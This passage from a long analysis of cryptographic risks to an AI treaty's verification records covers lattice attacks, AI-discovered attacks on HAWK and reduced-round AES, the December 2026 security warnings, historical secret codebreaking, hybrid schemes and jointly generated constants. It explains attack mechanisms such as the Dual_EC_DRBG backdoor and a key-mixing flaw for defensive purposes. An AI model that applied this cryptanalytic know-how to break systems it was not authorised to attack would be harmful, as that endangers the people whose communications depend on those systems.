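Neither attack works on lattices or codes, but they show that specialists can study a scheme for more than ten years and miss a complete break, which may then come with little warning. They also left NIST with fewer alternatives. A post on NIST's public forum, *Lattice Sieving Improvement and Concerns*, warned that attacks on other signature candidates had made the process effectively reliant on lattices.

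Lattice schemes have usually weakened gradually. Daniel J. Bernstein, a cryptographer who has long criticised NIST's reliance on them, lists examples in *Understanding lattice risks* (cr.yp.to blog, 2026). In 2010, researchers estimated that breaking a 256-dimensional LWE scheme would take about 2¹⁵⁰ operations. Many small improvements to attacks have since made that estimate far too high, and two more papers claimed speedups in late 2025.

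Schemes based on ideal lattices, the single-block kind, have fared worse. A quantum computer could efficiently break a well-known 2009 system for computing on encrypted data if the system uses the standard ring structure. Kyber, ML-KEM's predecessor, uses a grid of several blocks partly because of such attacks. PQShield (2026) evaluated ML-KEM and concluded that attacks on its structure did no better than general ones. Bernstein cites a February 2026 paper that claims exploiting the structure lowers security by a few bits, which would be a small exception.

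Some reported breaks have been mistakes. In April 2024 Yilei Chen claimed a fast quantum algorithm for lattice problems. Finding the error took eight days, according to TechTarget's *RSAC panel debates confidence in post-quantum cryptography* (2024). Schneier on Security's *Lattice-Based Cryptosystems and Quantum Cryptanalysis* (2024) explains that one step relied on a function being periodic when it wasn't. *A New Paper Claims to Break ML-KEM, Falcon, Hawk, and NTRU* (2026) describes another failed claim, in which the supposed attack calculated a value that was the same for every secret key.

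In a disputed 2026 draft, Simon claimed to have a quantum algorithm for a problem closely related to LWE. Simon replaced a faulty proof in the first version, but fprox later added "No!" to the title of *Is Some Lattice-Based Post-Quantum Cryptography Broken?* The draft is therefore not good evidence of a weakness.

### The AI-found attacks of July 2026

In July 2026 Anthropic published two attacks that its model Claude Mythos Preview found. The attacks were real advances but did not affect any system in use.

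One attack was against HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme that had reached the third round of a NIST competition after two rounds of expert review over two years. A HAWK signer starts with a simple lattice and publishes a disguised description of it. The private key reveals how to undo the disguise. Earlier researchers had proved that an attacker could exploit a certain kind of symmetry in the disguised lattice, but they didn't know whether such a symmetry could be found efficiently. The model found one and used it to narrow the search for the key.

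The attack roughly halves HAWK's effective key length. Anthropic estimates that recovering a key for the smallest version, HAWK-256, now takes about 2³⁸ operations instead of 2⁶⁴, or about 67 million times less work. The Hacker News (2026) gives the new estimates for the larger versions, which are still impractical to attack:

| Version | Earlier estimate | New estimate |
|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | 2⁶⁴ operations | 2³⁸ operations |
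| HAWK-512 | 2¹⁵⁰ gates | 2¹⁰⁸ gates |
| HAWK-1024 | 2²⁸⁸ gates | 2¹⁸² gates |

Finding, developing and testing the attack took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000. Several copies of the model worked together, with access to published papers and mathematical software. One copy dismissed the key idea as infeasible before another found a way to use it. Their human supervisor had a background in theoretical computer science but was not a lattice specialist, and mostly advised on managing the project.

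This attack was relatively easy to check because Anthropic could run it from start to finish on newly generated HAWK-256 keys. The company also consulted academics and sent the attack to HAWK's designers in June. The designers confirmed it and withdrew HAWK from the competition in July. Doubling the key size would have restored HAWK's security but removed much of its advantage over its rivals.

The other attack was on a shortened version of AES-128. The full cipher scrambles data in ten rounds, and cryptographers often study versions with fewer rounds to see how close their methods come to breaking it. The best earlier attacks on seven rounds used a large table to compare calculations from both ends of the cipher, and part of the work was trying 256 possible values. The model found a fingerprint that is the same for all 256, so the attacker no longer has to try each one. Each fingerprint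 takes longer to calculate, but the overall gain was still a factor of 200 to 800.

The attack on AES is still impractical because it requires the key's owner to encrypt about 2¹⁰⁵ blocks chosen by the attacker. At 16 bytes per block, that is more than two billion billion times the data in all the signed reports of our example treaty.

The model took about a week to develop the AES attack, which also cost roughly $100,000. Nobody can run the attack, so two researchers spent nearly a month checking the argument. Anthropic acknowledges that these researchers were not specialists in cryptography, so this evidence is weaker than the working attack on HAWK. The cryptographer Matthew Green also considers the two results very different in quality on his blog, Cryptography Engineering (2026).

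Anthropic also reported attacks on shortened ciphers. One recovers the key of LEA, a cipher for small devices, in under an hour on a desktop computer when the cipher is cut from 24 rounds to 13. None works against a full cipher in common use. For a treaty, the price of the searches matters more than any one result. A government could pay for 300 searches at $100,000 each with about a thousandth of what a million H100s cost in 2025.

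### The lattice papers of November 2026

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattice problems, with results from unreleased Claude models. It had privately shared the findings with several cryptographers two weeks earlier, according to Coin Insider's *Anthropic's AI-Discovered Quantum Attack Poses No Immediate Threat to Current Encryption*. The main paper describes a quantum algorithm for some structured lattice problems, including versions of Ring-LWE and Module-LWE. Root.cz reports that, when the problem grows in a particular way, the algorithm's running time is "quasi-polynomial", which means it grows far more slowly than exponential time.

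Such an algorithm can be faster than an older one at very large sizes but slower at practical ones. As an invented example, suppose an old attack on a problem of size *n* takes 2^(*n*/4) steps and a new one takes 2^((log₂ *n*)³).

| Size *n* | Old attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 2²⁵⁶ | 2¹⁰⁰⁰ |
| 4,096 | 2¹⁰²⁴ | 2¹⁷²⁸ |
| 16,384 | 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ | 2²⁷⁴⁴ |

At *n* = 1,024, the new attack is far too slow to be practical. It becomes faster than the old one somewhere between *n* = 8,192 and 16,384, where no computer could come close to running either. These formulas don't describe Anthropic's algorithm, but it has the same general property.

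The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 cryptographers independent of Anthropic, assessed the papers on the same day. It concluded that the attack would need more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, to break even the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA (The Tech Portal, *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption*, 2026). NPR gave the figure in qubits, but the other accounts refer to operations. Other known attacks need far fewer operations, although they are still impractical. According to Coin Insider, Anthropic found no improved attack on the mainstream lattice schemes for ordinary computers.

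The panel concluded that enlarging the standards in a certain way would increase their quantum security much more slowly than experts had believed, and it considered the result important for this reason (*Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*, The Free Press Journal). Changing schemes may therefore be a more reliable response to future attacks than lengthening keys. For now, the panel still recommends the highest security level each application can support.

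The other three papers raised Anthropic's confidence in unstructured lattices, where the attacker has no repeating pattern to use. According to MeriTalk, they examine how solving one lattice problem helps to solve another, and refine estimates of how well existing methods work. The panel agreed that unstructured lattices may be harder to attack. More precise estimates for existing methods can't rule out an entirely new one.

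Unstructured schemes also need careful design. Bernstein describes an attack on the original FrodoKEM-640 in which someone who collects about a trillion ciphertexts sent to one public key can feasibly decrypt one of them. The 263 billion reports in our example treaty would provide about a quarter of those ciphertexts if all used one key. The designers have since revised FrodoKEM to prevent this attack.

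The main paper also comes with computer-checked proofs of its central claims, written in Lean. These make a simple logical mistake like Chen's much less likely. But Knodel (2026) cautions in *How to Respond* that a formally verified proof doesn't necessarily establish the security consequences people attribute to it. Also, nobody can run the algorithm at a useful size to test the estimates of the computing resources it needs.

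### How several lines of research are converging

Other researchers have recently made progress on a related quantum problem, the dihedral coset problem, in which an attacker tries to recover a hidden number by combining many quantum samples that each carry a little information about it. Wen and Zheng (2026) proved that Module-LWE is as hard as a structured variant of this problem, so a suitable algorithm for that variant would threaten ML-KEM and ML-DSA.

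*Cyclotomic Cosets* (2026) gives a quasi-polynomial algorithm for another version. It does not break LWE because it requires more samples than anyone can generate from an LWE problem. For *n* = 1,024, such an algorithm might need about 2¹⁰⁰ samples, while an LWE instance could supply only a few million. These figures ignore details that would change the exact numbers, but the gap is very large.

*A Quasipolynomial Quantum Algorithm for the Vector Dihedral Coset Problem* (2026) has the same limitation. To attack LWE with its algorithm, someone would have to make it work with far fewer samples or find a way to produce many more. The paper's author credits ChatGPT-5.6 Sol with finding the main result in conversation and says that a human checked and simplified it.

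Some cryptographers are already preparing for that possibility. *Beyond LWE* (2026) examines which assumptions would survive if somebody solved the dihedral coset problem. It also points out that the theoretical guarantees for Ring-LWE and Module-LWE hold only if certain problems on structured lattices are hard. If those problems turn out to be easy, the guarantees give no reassurance, even if ML-KEM remains hard to break.

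### A limited warning or a result of no practical weight

Anthropic called its main result "a limited signal" that researchers could find weaknesses in structured lattices in the future. It still considers ML-KEM and ML-DSA two of the strongest public-key schemes available. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, is more worried, and told NPR that cryptography is in "a period of enormous volatility". According to The Block, the Ethereum researcher Justin Drake accepts that the attack currently requires impractical resources but says that such large requirements have often fallen.

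Others see little reason for concern. The Block also reported that the cryptocurrency executive Mert Mumtaz called the papers a "nothingburger". The MIT computer scientist Vinod Vaikuntanathan told NPR that the attack matters only in a world with quantum computers at least as large as the Earth, but he praised Anthropic for testing lattice encryption.

Both views are reasonable, but for different periods. A bank choosing encryption for next year can ignore an attack that takes more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations. Ordinary engineering improvements would not make the attack practical, since even a millionfold speedup would subtract only about 20 from the exponent. A new idea could reduce the exponent much more. In the invented example above, replacing the cube with a square would cut the number of operations at *n* = 1,024 from 2¹⁰⁰⁰ to 2¹⁰⁰. Nobody knows whether a similar improvement to Anthropic's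 algorithm is possible.

The limited warning is therefore the better reading for a treaty record that must stay secret until 2054. Charles Guillemet, chief technology officer of the hardware wallet company Ledger, raises the same concern about data collected now and decrypted decades later, according to CryptoPotato's *Anthropic’s Quantum Algorithm Sparks Encryption Fears, But Is There Any Real Threat?*. The panel expects researchers to improve the attack soon, though no improvement seems to have appeared in the first days of December. It recommends continuing to move to post-quantum schemes, because delay would prolong the use of RSA and elliptic curves, which a much smaller quantum computer could break. It also wants NIST to prioritise more varied public-key schemes, even if they are less efficient.

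### Combining schemes safely

The panel also recommends hybrids that combine schemes based on different mathematics. A hybrid is only as good as the method that combines them. For encryption, each scheme produces its own shared secret, and the software should hash them together with both ciphertexts:

session key = hash(label, secret 1, secret 2, ciphertext 1, ciphertext 2)

The label identifies the protocol and the two schemes. The secrets need fixed lengths, because otherwise "12" followed by "3" would give the same input as "1" followed by "23". An attacker who breaks one scheme still lacks the other secret, so the session key looks random to them.

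The hash includes the ciphertexts to stop an attacker from mixing parts of different messages. Suppose the software instead made the session key by combining the two secrets bit by bit, as a one-time pad combines a message and a key. The target message contains secrets *A* and *B*. An attacker makes two new secrets, *C* and *D*, and sends the recipient three messages that mix the old and new ciphertexts. The resulting session keys are *A* + *D*, *C* + *B* and *C* + *D*, where + means the bitwise combination. If the attacker can learn these keys, perhaps from a badly designed error report or careless logging, combining all three cancels *C* and *D* and leaves *A* + *B*, the target message's key. This works even if nobody has broken either scheme. When the hash includes the ciphertexts, the three keys have no useful relation to the target's.

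The Verifier must accept a message only if both signatures are valid. If it accepts either one alone, an attacker only has to break the weaker scheme. The signer should also state in the signed message that it requires two signatures, and include a hash of both public keys. Otherwise, an attacker could remove one signature and present the message to a system that expects only the other. The signer should not use either key to sign messages for single-signature systems.

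Once a quantum computer can break ECDSA, Caliptra's pair of ECDSA and ML-DSA-87 will be only as strong as ML-DSA. A pair of ML-DSA and SLH-DSA would still rely on two different problems, but its signatures would be much larger.

### The odds over thirty years

Requiring valid signatures from two schemes can greatly reduce the risk of failure. Suppose each scheme has a 1 per cent chance of being broken each year. Its chance of being broken within 30 years is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26 per cent. If the two schemes fail independently, the chance that both are broken is 0.26 × 0.26, or about 7 per cent. Accepting either signature would raise the risk to about 45 per cent, because breaking one scheme would be enough.

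The 1 per cent yearly risk is an assumption, but it is consistent with the record of the oldest schemes. RSA dates from 1977 and elliptic-curve cryptography from 1985, giving them about 90 years of combined use without a general break by ordinary computers. A yearly risk of 1 per cent would give about a 40 per cent chance of such a record. Newer schemes have done much worse. Of the 15 schemes in NIST's third round in July 2020, researchers broke or badly weakened three within two years (SIKE and the signature schemes Rainbow and GeMSS). That is about 10 per cent a year, although a scheme that survives standardisation should be safer than an average candidate.

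Real schemes are unlikely to fail independently. ML-KEM and FrodoKEM both depend on the learning with errors (LWE) problem, so a good general LWE algorithm would break both. Code-based schemes are less closely related, but decoding also means solving equations with errors, and an insight about one problem might help with the other. An AI model that can search through hundreds of ideas a week may also find several breaks in a short time. Faulty random-number software could defeat any pair of schemes.

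The table still puts each scheme's total risk at 1 per cent a year but assumes that some breaks affect both at once. The 25-year row covers one record. The 55-year row covers the period from the first record in 2029 until the last one no longer needs secrecy in 2084, and assumes the parties never change schemes.

| Period | One scheme fails | Both fail, independent | Both fail, a fifth of the risk shared | Both fail, half of the risk shared |
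|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 years | 22% | 5% | 8% | 13% |
| 30 years | 26% | 7% | 10% | 16% |
| 55 years | 42% | 18% | 22% | 28% |

If AI raised the yearly risk to 3 per cent, one scheme would have a 60 per cent chance of failing within 30 years, and two independent schemes would have a 36 per cent chance of both failing. The parties could add a third scheme, but it would help much less if the same discoveries affected all three.

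Signatures made with two schemes are safer than these figures suggest, because the parties can replace a broken scheme while the other still works. If replacement takes two years and each of two independent schemes has a 1 per cent chance of being broken each year, the chance that the second breaks before the first is replaced is only about 1 per cent over the whole treaty. This holds only if the first break becomes public. Replacing an encryption scheme does not protect ciphertexts that a rival has already copied, so the table's figures still apply to encryption.

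### The dispute over hybrids

Most cryptographers accept that a hybrid can be safer in principle, but they disagree about whether ML-KEM needs to be combined with elliptic curves. In June 2026 the Internet Engineering Task Force was voting on whether to publish a version of TLS that used ML-KEM alone, and Bernstein urged people to oppose publication.

Supporters of using ML-KEM alone point out that it has survived years of public review and that no known attack exploiting its structure does much better than general methods. A hybrid needs more code and more testing, and engineers will have to remove the elliptic curve later, when it no longer protects anything. The NSA accepts this reasoning for national security systems and does not require hybrids in CNSA 2.0, but Germany's and France's cybersecurity agencies have recommended them.

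Bernstein's best argument for keeping an elliptic curve alongside ML-KEM is that the new software may be flawed. The reference code for Kyber went through three rounds of urgent patches because the time it took to run could reveal secret information, and most other ML-KEM libraries also needed patches. Mathematical review of ML-KEM can't prevent such mistakes. On his cr.yp.to blog, Bernstein compares the elliptic curve to a seatbelt, since it adds very little overhead and limits the damage if the new scheme or its software fails. It adds only 64 bytes to a handshake, so the objection to it rests mostly on complexity. Bernstein's case is the stronger one for the next several years, while ML-KEM software is new and no quantum computer can break the elliptic curve.

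An elliptic curve gives the treaty's long-lived records much less protection. If someone breaks ML-KEM in 2033 and a quantum computer arrives in 2036, a stored hybrid record from 2029 stays secret only three years longer than one protected by ML-KEM alone, and still loses 18 of its 25 years of secrecy. The parties therefore need a second post-quantum algorithm alongside ML-KEM. Classic McEliece is the best candidate because it is old, well studied and doesn't use lattices.

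Classic McEliece's large public key is a minor problem for chips that report to a single inspectorate, though it is a serious one for a web browser that contacts thousands of sites. Inspectors could load the inspectorate's 1.4-megabyte key onto each accelerator at installation, and each new session would then add only a 208-byte ciphertext. A fixed key has no forward secrecy, so the inspectorate should issue a new one every year and destroy the old private key. Sending the new key to a million accelerators would take about 1.4 terabytes a year. The software would hash the McEliece secret together with the ML-KEM secret and the AES key that inspectors deliver by hand, so a rival would have to obtain all three to read the record.

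## A rival that secretly can break the cryptography

Treaty parties can renew timestamps, replace attestation keys and change proof systems in time only if they know that the old cryptography is weakening. A state that can break it may keep that ability secret. It might have found an unpublished mathematical attack, built a secret quantum computer, or planted a weakness in a standard before others adopted it.

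A hidden quantum computer is easier to guard against than an unpublished attack or a planted weakness, because it gains its owner little if the treaty's records use post-quantum schemes from the first day. It would also be hard to hide. The superconducting design of Babbush and colleagues needs up to half a million qubits, which would require large refrigerators and many specialist staff. The other two would be easier to hide, since an unpublished attack is only a document and a planted weakness may depend on a single secret number.

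### Why a state would read more than it forges

A state that can break its rival's encryption can copy the records and decrypt them in its own building. Nobody else can observe this, and the state can do it for years while fully complying with the treaty.

A state that can break signatures could forge reports to hide its own violations or incriminate its rival. But every forged report goes to the inspectors, who can compare it with other evidence immediately or many years later. If they expose the forgery, the parties will replace the broken scheme. If the same attack also let the forger read encrypted records, it will lose access to all new ones.

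Suppose reading a rival's records is worth 10 units a year and the state expects the scheme to stay in use for ten more years. If its attack were exposed, it would lose 100 units. A forgery that gains 30 units but has a 40 per cent chance of exposing the attack carries an expected loss of 40 units, so the state does better to keep reading. If the scheme has only two years left, the state would lose 20 units from exposure, the expected loss is 8, and the forgery is worthwhile. These numbers are invented and leave out any penalty for the violation itself, but they suggest that forgery becomes more tempting when public researchers are getting close to the same attack, or when the parties have announced a date for changing schemes.

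### How long past secrets lasted

Britain's handling of Ultra, its intelligence from decrypted German messages in the Second World War, fits this reasoning. Polish mathematicians were reading messages from Germany's Enigma machine by early 1933 and passed their methods to Britain and France in 1939. Before attacking a supply convoy that Ultra had located in the Mediterranean, the British often flew an aircraft over it so that the crews would blame the aircraft for their discovery. German investigators repeatedly concluded that Enigma was secure. Even so, the German navy added a fourth rotor to its U-boat machines in February 1942, and Britain could not read most U-boat messages for about ten months. A routine change of cryptography can therefore hurt a secret codebreaker even if the victim doesn't know about the break.

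The Swiss company Crypto AG sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries, though never to the Soviet Union or China. In 1970 the American and West German intelligence services secretly bought the company, and they had many of its machines weakened so that they could read the messages. After a bombing in Berlin in 1986, President Reagan publicly cited intercepted Libyan messages. Libya and Iran both used Crypto AG machines. Iran became suspicious but took six years to act. Journalists published the full story in 2020.

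Dual_EC_DRBG, a random-number generator that NIST standardised in 2006, appears to have contained a planted weakness. The generator uses two points on an elliptic curve, *P* and *Q*. At each step it takes a secret number *r*, outputs most of the digits of *rQ*, and uses *rP* to make its next secret. Anyone who knows a number *d* for which *P* = *dQ* can multiply *rQ* by *d* to get *rP*, and then predict all its later output. The output leaves out 16 bits of *rQ*, but an attacker can try all 65,536 possibilities. Whoever chose the points could have chosen *d* first, and the standard did not explain where *Q* came from.

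Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed this out in August 2007. In 2013 newspapers reported, based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the NSA had worked to weaken the standard, and NIST withdrew the generator in 2014. Nobody has publicly shown that the NSA knew *d*. But in 2015 the network company Juniper found unauthorised code in its firewalls, and outside researchers found that someone had replaced the *Q* in its version of the generator in 2012. That person could probably decrypt Juniper customers' private network traffic. A planted weakness therefore also endangers the state that planted it, since a rival may need to change only one number to take it over.

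Secret knowledge has sometimes strengthened a standard instead. The IBM team that designed DES, the US encryption standard of 1977, knew by 1974 about differential cryptanalysis, which tracks how small changes to a message affect the ciphertext. They made DES resist it and, after talks with the NSA, kept the method secret. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published it in 1990. The NSA also pressed for a shorter key, which made DES easier to break by trying every key. In 1977, a rival could not have told which of the agency's unexplained changes strengthened DES.

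GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, was once ahead of academics in making codes. James Ellis described the principle of public-key cryptography there in 1970, and Clifford Cocks found what is now called RSA in 1973. GCHQ did not reveal this work until 1997, but academics found both ideas independently within a few years.

Flame, a spying program that researchers discovered on Middle Eastern computers in 2012, is a rare documented case of a secret attack used for forgery. Its makers forged a Microsoft certificate, which let Flame pose as a Windows update. They did this by creating two certificates with the same hash under MD5, an old hash function. Academics had published ways to do this in 2007, but Marc Stevens, a Dutch cryptographer, found that Flame's makers had used a different method. He could work this out from the forged certificate alone, which Flame had to send to the computers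 it attacked, because such attacks leave recognisable patterns in the file.

| Case | What was secret | Secret from | Public from | Length of the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultra | Ability to read Enigma | 1933 | 1974 | About 41 years, including 12 before Germany's defeat |
| Crypto AG | Intelligence services' ownership and the weakened machines | 1970 | 2020 | 50 years, with suspicions from 1986 |
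| Differential cryptanalysis | A general method of attacking ciphers | 1974 or earlier | 1990 | At least 16 years |
| Public-key cryptography at GCHQ | The principle, then an RSA-type scheme | 1970 and 1973 | 1976 and 1977 | 6 years and 4 years |
| Dual_EC_DRBG | A probable planted weakness | 2006 | Warning in 2007, leaked documents in 2013 | 1 year to the warning, 7 to the documents |
| Flame | A new method of making MD5 collisions | 2010 or earlier | 2012 | At least 2 years |

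### Whether public research has caught up

Few people outside governments studied cryptography in the early 1970s, but thousands do now, and some of governments' later leads over public researchers have been much shorter. In 1995 the NSA replaced SHA-0, a hash function published two years earlier, because of a flaw it didn't explain. Two French researchers published an attack on SHA-0 in 1998. That same year the NSA declassified Skipjack, a 32-round cipher, and within a year academics had an attack on 31 of the rounds, which showed that the NSA's designers had left almost no margin against methods the public could soon develop.

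The agency also has less freedom than it once had to keep breaks secret, because it now protects American secrets with public algorithms. If it knew of a practical attack on AES-256 or ML-KEM-1024 and kept it secret, it would risk a rival finding the same attack and using it against the United States. This is good evidence that the agency knows of no general break, but weaker evidence against a planted weakness, which only someone with the secret number can easily use.

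The historical record is also biased towards optimism, because it omits leads that are still secret. A fifty-year lead that began in 1990 would not come to light until 2040. The case for narrower leads is therefore strong for algorithms that many public researchers have attacked for years, but doubtful for new schemes. This case also assumes that the best researchers and tools remain in the open, and AI companies may be changing that.

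### The warnings of December 2026

In late November 2026, rumours spread that AI companies had made a major advance in codebreaking. Mediasat's *Cryptographers form a group to help respond if internet encryption is broken* (2026) reports that, according to the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, the rumours mainly concerned a fast way to factor large numbers on ordinary computers, which would break RSA. No company had confirmed them, and the publicly known results were much more modest. Freedom Bunker's *Cryptography’s Biggest Names Assemble Code-Break Response Team As Anthropic Engineer Sparks Frenzy* (2026) reports that in September the Anthropic engineer Steve Weis factored an 896-bit RSA number with help from the company's Claude model and up to 2,048 graphics processors. Factoring a 2,048-bit number with the best published method would take tens of billions of times as much work.

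On 2 December the NSA told the operators of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. It said that AI companies had disclosed "recent discoveries" affecting some cryptographic systems currently in use (Associated Press' *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems*, 2026). A US official said the warning concerned a different discovery from the lattice papers Anthropic had published two days earlier, but would not name the companies involved (Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*).

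Much of the advisory concerns equipment that is hard to change. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the NSA singled out firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust. New devices need quantum-resistant versions of both, or their owners may later have to replace the hardware. The agency also told operators to list everywhere they use vulnerable algorithms, plan the replacement of existing equipment, and buy systems with enough spare memory and processing power for future algorithms. According to CBS News, it told them to isolate and monitor anything they can't fix immediately. This advice applies to treaty accelerators, because nobody can rewrite their boot code.

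The NSA and two other US government offices also issued a calmer joint statement, according to Associated Press. They saw no "immediate and widespread threat" to today's cryptography from the latest AI results. The two documents are compatible, because an attack can be serious for a few systems, or in a few years, without endangering most systems now. The statement's wording does not rule out a narrow threat that is already practical.

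Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle backed the government's advice. Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, said the companies had been briefed on information they could not yet make public, according to The Korea Times' *Why the race is on to protect encryption*. Britain's government and Germany's cybersecurity agency saw no immediate threat, but Bitcoin fell by nearly 14 per cent the next day.

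iFeng's *AI突破令现有加密标准面临更早威胁* (2026) relays more details from the Financial Times. Two people familiar with the disclosures said they did not include a break of RSA-2048. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, described the discovery as new and valid, and the centre said it concerned other algorithms now in use. The public still doesn't know which algorithms these are, whether the attack lets someone read messages or forge signatures, what resources it requires, or whether it needs a quantum computer.

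A rival government would find the warning hard to interpret. The NSA's advice to leave the old schemes looks sincere, because the agency gives the same advice to the operators of the most sensitive US systems. But the Chinese government can't check the undisclosed finding, and it might suspect that the US wants the world to adopt standards it can already break. Meanwhile, the US government knows about a weakness in deployed cryptography that most other governments probably can't identify.

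### When AI companies find the attacks

The NSA may be trying to keep such findings within a small circle. The New York Times reported that the agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and confine any further work to a small team that coordinates with the NSA (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). Neither the agency nor the companies had confirmed or denied this. The NSA has also reportedly spent months testing cryptographic standards with AI and keeps the results secret (Cornelißen, 2026, *NSA bat OpenAI und Anthropic um Forschungspause*). In November, OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, had warned staff not to use internal AI systems without permission on mathematical problems whose solutions could break cryptography, according to iFeng.

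There is a reasonable case for this secrecy, because publishing a practical attack before anyone can replace the broken scheme would help criminals and hostile states. But the arrangement would also give one of the two main governments in an AI treaty early access to discoveries that might once have come from universities.

Private companies could still shorten a state's secret lead, because several with similar models may find the same attack. Suppose each capable team has a 10 per cent chance of finding a particular weakness in a year. A state that already knows the weakness then has a 10 per cent chance of losing its lead within a year if there is one other team, and a 65 per cent chance if there are ten working independently. CBS News notes that AI companies have proved vulnerable to hacking, so thieves might also end the lead by stealing an attack soon after a company finds it. None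 of this helps the treaty if every team that learns of the weakness keeps it secret.

A treaty that restricts AI could unintentionally make a lead in breaking cryptography last longer. If it stops most companies from training stronger models, the few organisations that already have the best ones may remain the only ones able to find certain attacks. Inspectors who count training operations would not notice a state using an old, lawful model to search for flaws in the treaty's cryptography.

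Chris Peikert, a cryptographer at the University of Michigan, has proposed that AI companies give academic cryptographers access to their strongest models and publish failed attacks as well as successful ones, according to The Block's *Leading cryptography researchers launch group for disclosing cryptographic breaks* (2026). He argues that uncertainty about undisclosed results "muddies decisions about which schemes to trust", as Coin Insider's *Top Cryptographers Form Review Group as AI Fuels Security Debate* reports. Peikert belongs to the Cryptography Incident Review Group, which advises on how to disclose breaks. Mediasat notes that the group's website does not explain how it will choose cases or whether it has any formal authority.

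Treaty parties could adapt Peikert's proposal by paying teams from both sides to attack the treaty's algorithms with the strongest available models and publish every result. This would not force a state to reveal an attack it already had, but it could reduce that state's advantage by making it more likely that someone else would find and announce the same attack.

### Why rivals reject each other's algorithms

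Even allies sometimes distrust an algorithm because of who designed it. *Distrustful U.S. allies force spy agency to back down in encryption fight*, which draws on interviews and emails seen by Reuters, reports that experts from countries including Germany, Japan and Israel opposed making two NSA encryption methods, Simon and Speck, international standards. They worried that the agency was promoting the methods because it knew how to break them. The experts could not point to an attack, but after Dual_EC_DRBG they were no longer willing to assume that the agency was acting in good faith. The NSA agreed to drop all but the strongest versions.

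Russian algorithms have met similar suspicion. Russia's hash function Streebog and its cipher Kuznyechik share a table that replaces each byte with another. The designers indicated that they found the table by random search. Academic cryptographers later found a strong hidden pattern in it, which a random table would almost certainly not have. This makes the designers' explanation hard to believe, though nobody has turned the pattern into an attack.

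China has its own standards for most cryptographic tasks, including SM2 for elliptic-curve signatures, SM3 for hashing and SM4 for encryption. A Chinese research association held a national competition for post-quantum algorithms and announced the winners in 2020. The public call of February 2025 covers new hash functions and ciphers as well as public-key schemes. In Russia, the standards committee TC 26 oversees work on post-quantum schemes. Russian proposals include Hypericum, a hash-based signature scheme that uses Streebog, and Shipovnik, a signature scheme based on error-correcting codes.

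These programmes give governments control over their own standards, but their schemes may still rely on the same mathematics as foreign ones. The three public-key winners of China's first competition, LAC.PKE, Aigis-enc and Aigis-sig, all use structured lattices, as ML-KEM and ML-DSA do. A single discovery about structured lattices could therefore weaken both the American and Chinese schemes. Similarly, Shor's algorithm would break both SM2 and ECDSA.

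### Algorithms and constants both sides can accept

The parties could choose their algorithms in a joint public competition, with cryptographers from both sides and from neutral states attacking every candidate. This is a good way to find ordinary weaknesses, but a state with a secret attack on one candidate would have a reason to support that candidate. If each side has a veto, it can exclude algorithms it distrusts without explaining why. Vetoing a scheme with no publicly known flaw may also suggest that the state has found one.

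Using one signature scheme from each side requires less agreement. Suppose every chip report carries one signature from an American scheme and one from a Chinese scheme, and the Verifier accepts it only if both are valid. When Washington inspects Chinese chips, it needs confidence only that China can't forge the American signature. Beijing has the same protection when it inspects American chips. Neither government has to trust the other's algorithm, and a neutral state can rely on the reports as long as nobody has broken both.

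Encryption software can similarly generate one stream of key bits with AES-256 and another with SM4, using independent keys, and combine both streams with the message. To read the message, a rival has to predict both streams. The methods that deliver the two keys must also rest on different mathematics, or one attack could reveal both keys.

This arrangement adds code that one side distrusts. A malicious program for one scheme could leak the other scheme's key, perhaps by hiding it in the random part of a signature. The parties would need to run the two schemes in separate parts of the chip and use signature methods that leave the signer no random choices. These precautions would make the chip harder to design and inspect, but the parties would probably agree to them more readily than they would fully trust a rival's mathematics.

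Openly derived constants address a narrower danger, that someone chose a number for its secret properties. Designers often take constants from a familiar source, such as the digits of π, to show that they had little freedom to choose. They may still have more freedom than it appears, because they could use π, *e* or the square root of 2, start at different digits, and apply different hash functions. In *How to manipulate curve standards*, Bernstein, Chou and colleagues found so many innocent-looking recipes that they could produce an elliptic curve whose defining number contained the string "BADA55". If one curve in a million had a secret weakness, a dishonest designer could search for a weak curve in the same way.

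The parties can remove this freedom by generating constants together. Each side picks a random number and publishes a commitment to it. Once both commitments are public, they reveal the numbers and hash them together. If at least one side chose its number randomly, the other can't steer the result. A state that disliked the result could refuse to reveal its number and demand another attempt, but everyone would see the refusal. If NIST had derived *Q* this way, nobody would have known *d*. ML-KEM and ML-DSA need this protection less, because the software expands a fresh random seed into a new lattice for each key pair.

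### Authentication that relies on no hard problem

A secret mathematical discovery can't defeat a method that doesn't rely on a hard problem. In work published in 1979 and 1981, Mark Wegman and Larry Carter of IBM showed how to authenticate messages without relying on one. The chip and the inspectorate share secret random numbers, which the chip uses to calculate a short tag for each report.

In a small example, the arithmetic uses the numbers 0 to 100 and wraps around at 101. The report consists of two numbers, 12 and 7. The secret numbers are *k* = 5, which the chip keeps for all its reports, and *b* = 30, which it uses only once. The tag is

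12*k* + 7*k*² + *b* = 60 + 175 + 30 = 265

which wraps around to 63. A forger who wants to change the 12 to 13 has to raise the tag by *k*. Seeing the 63 doesn't help, because for every possible *k* there is exactly one *b* that gives 63. The forger can only guess *k*, with a 1 in 101 chance of success. If the forger changes both numbers, at most two values of *k* can fit any new tag, so the chance is no more than 2 in 101.

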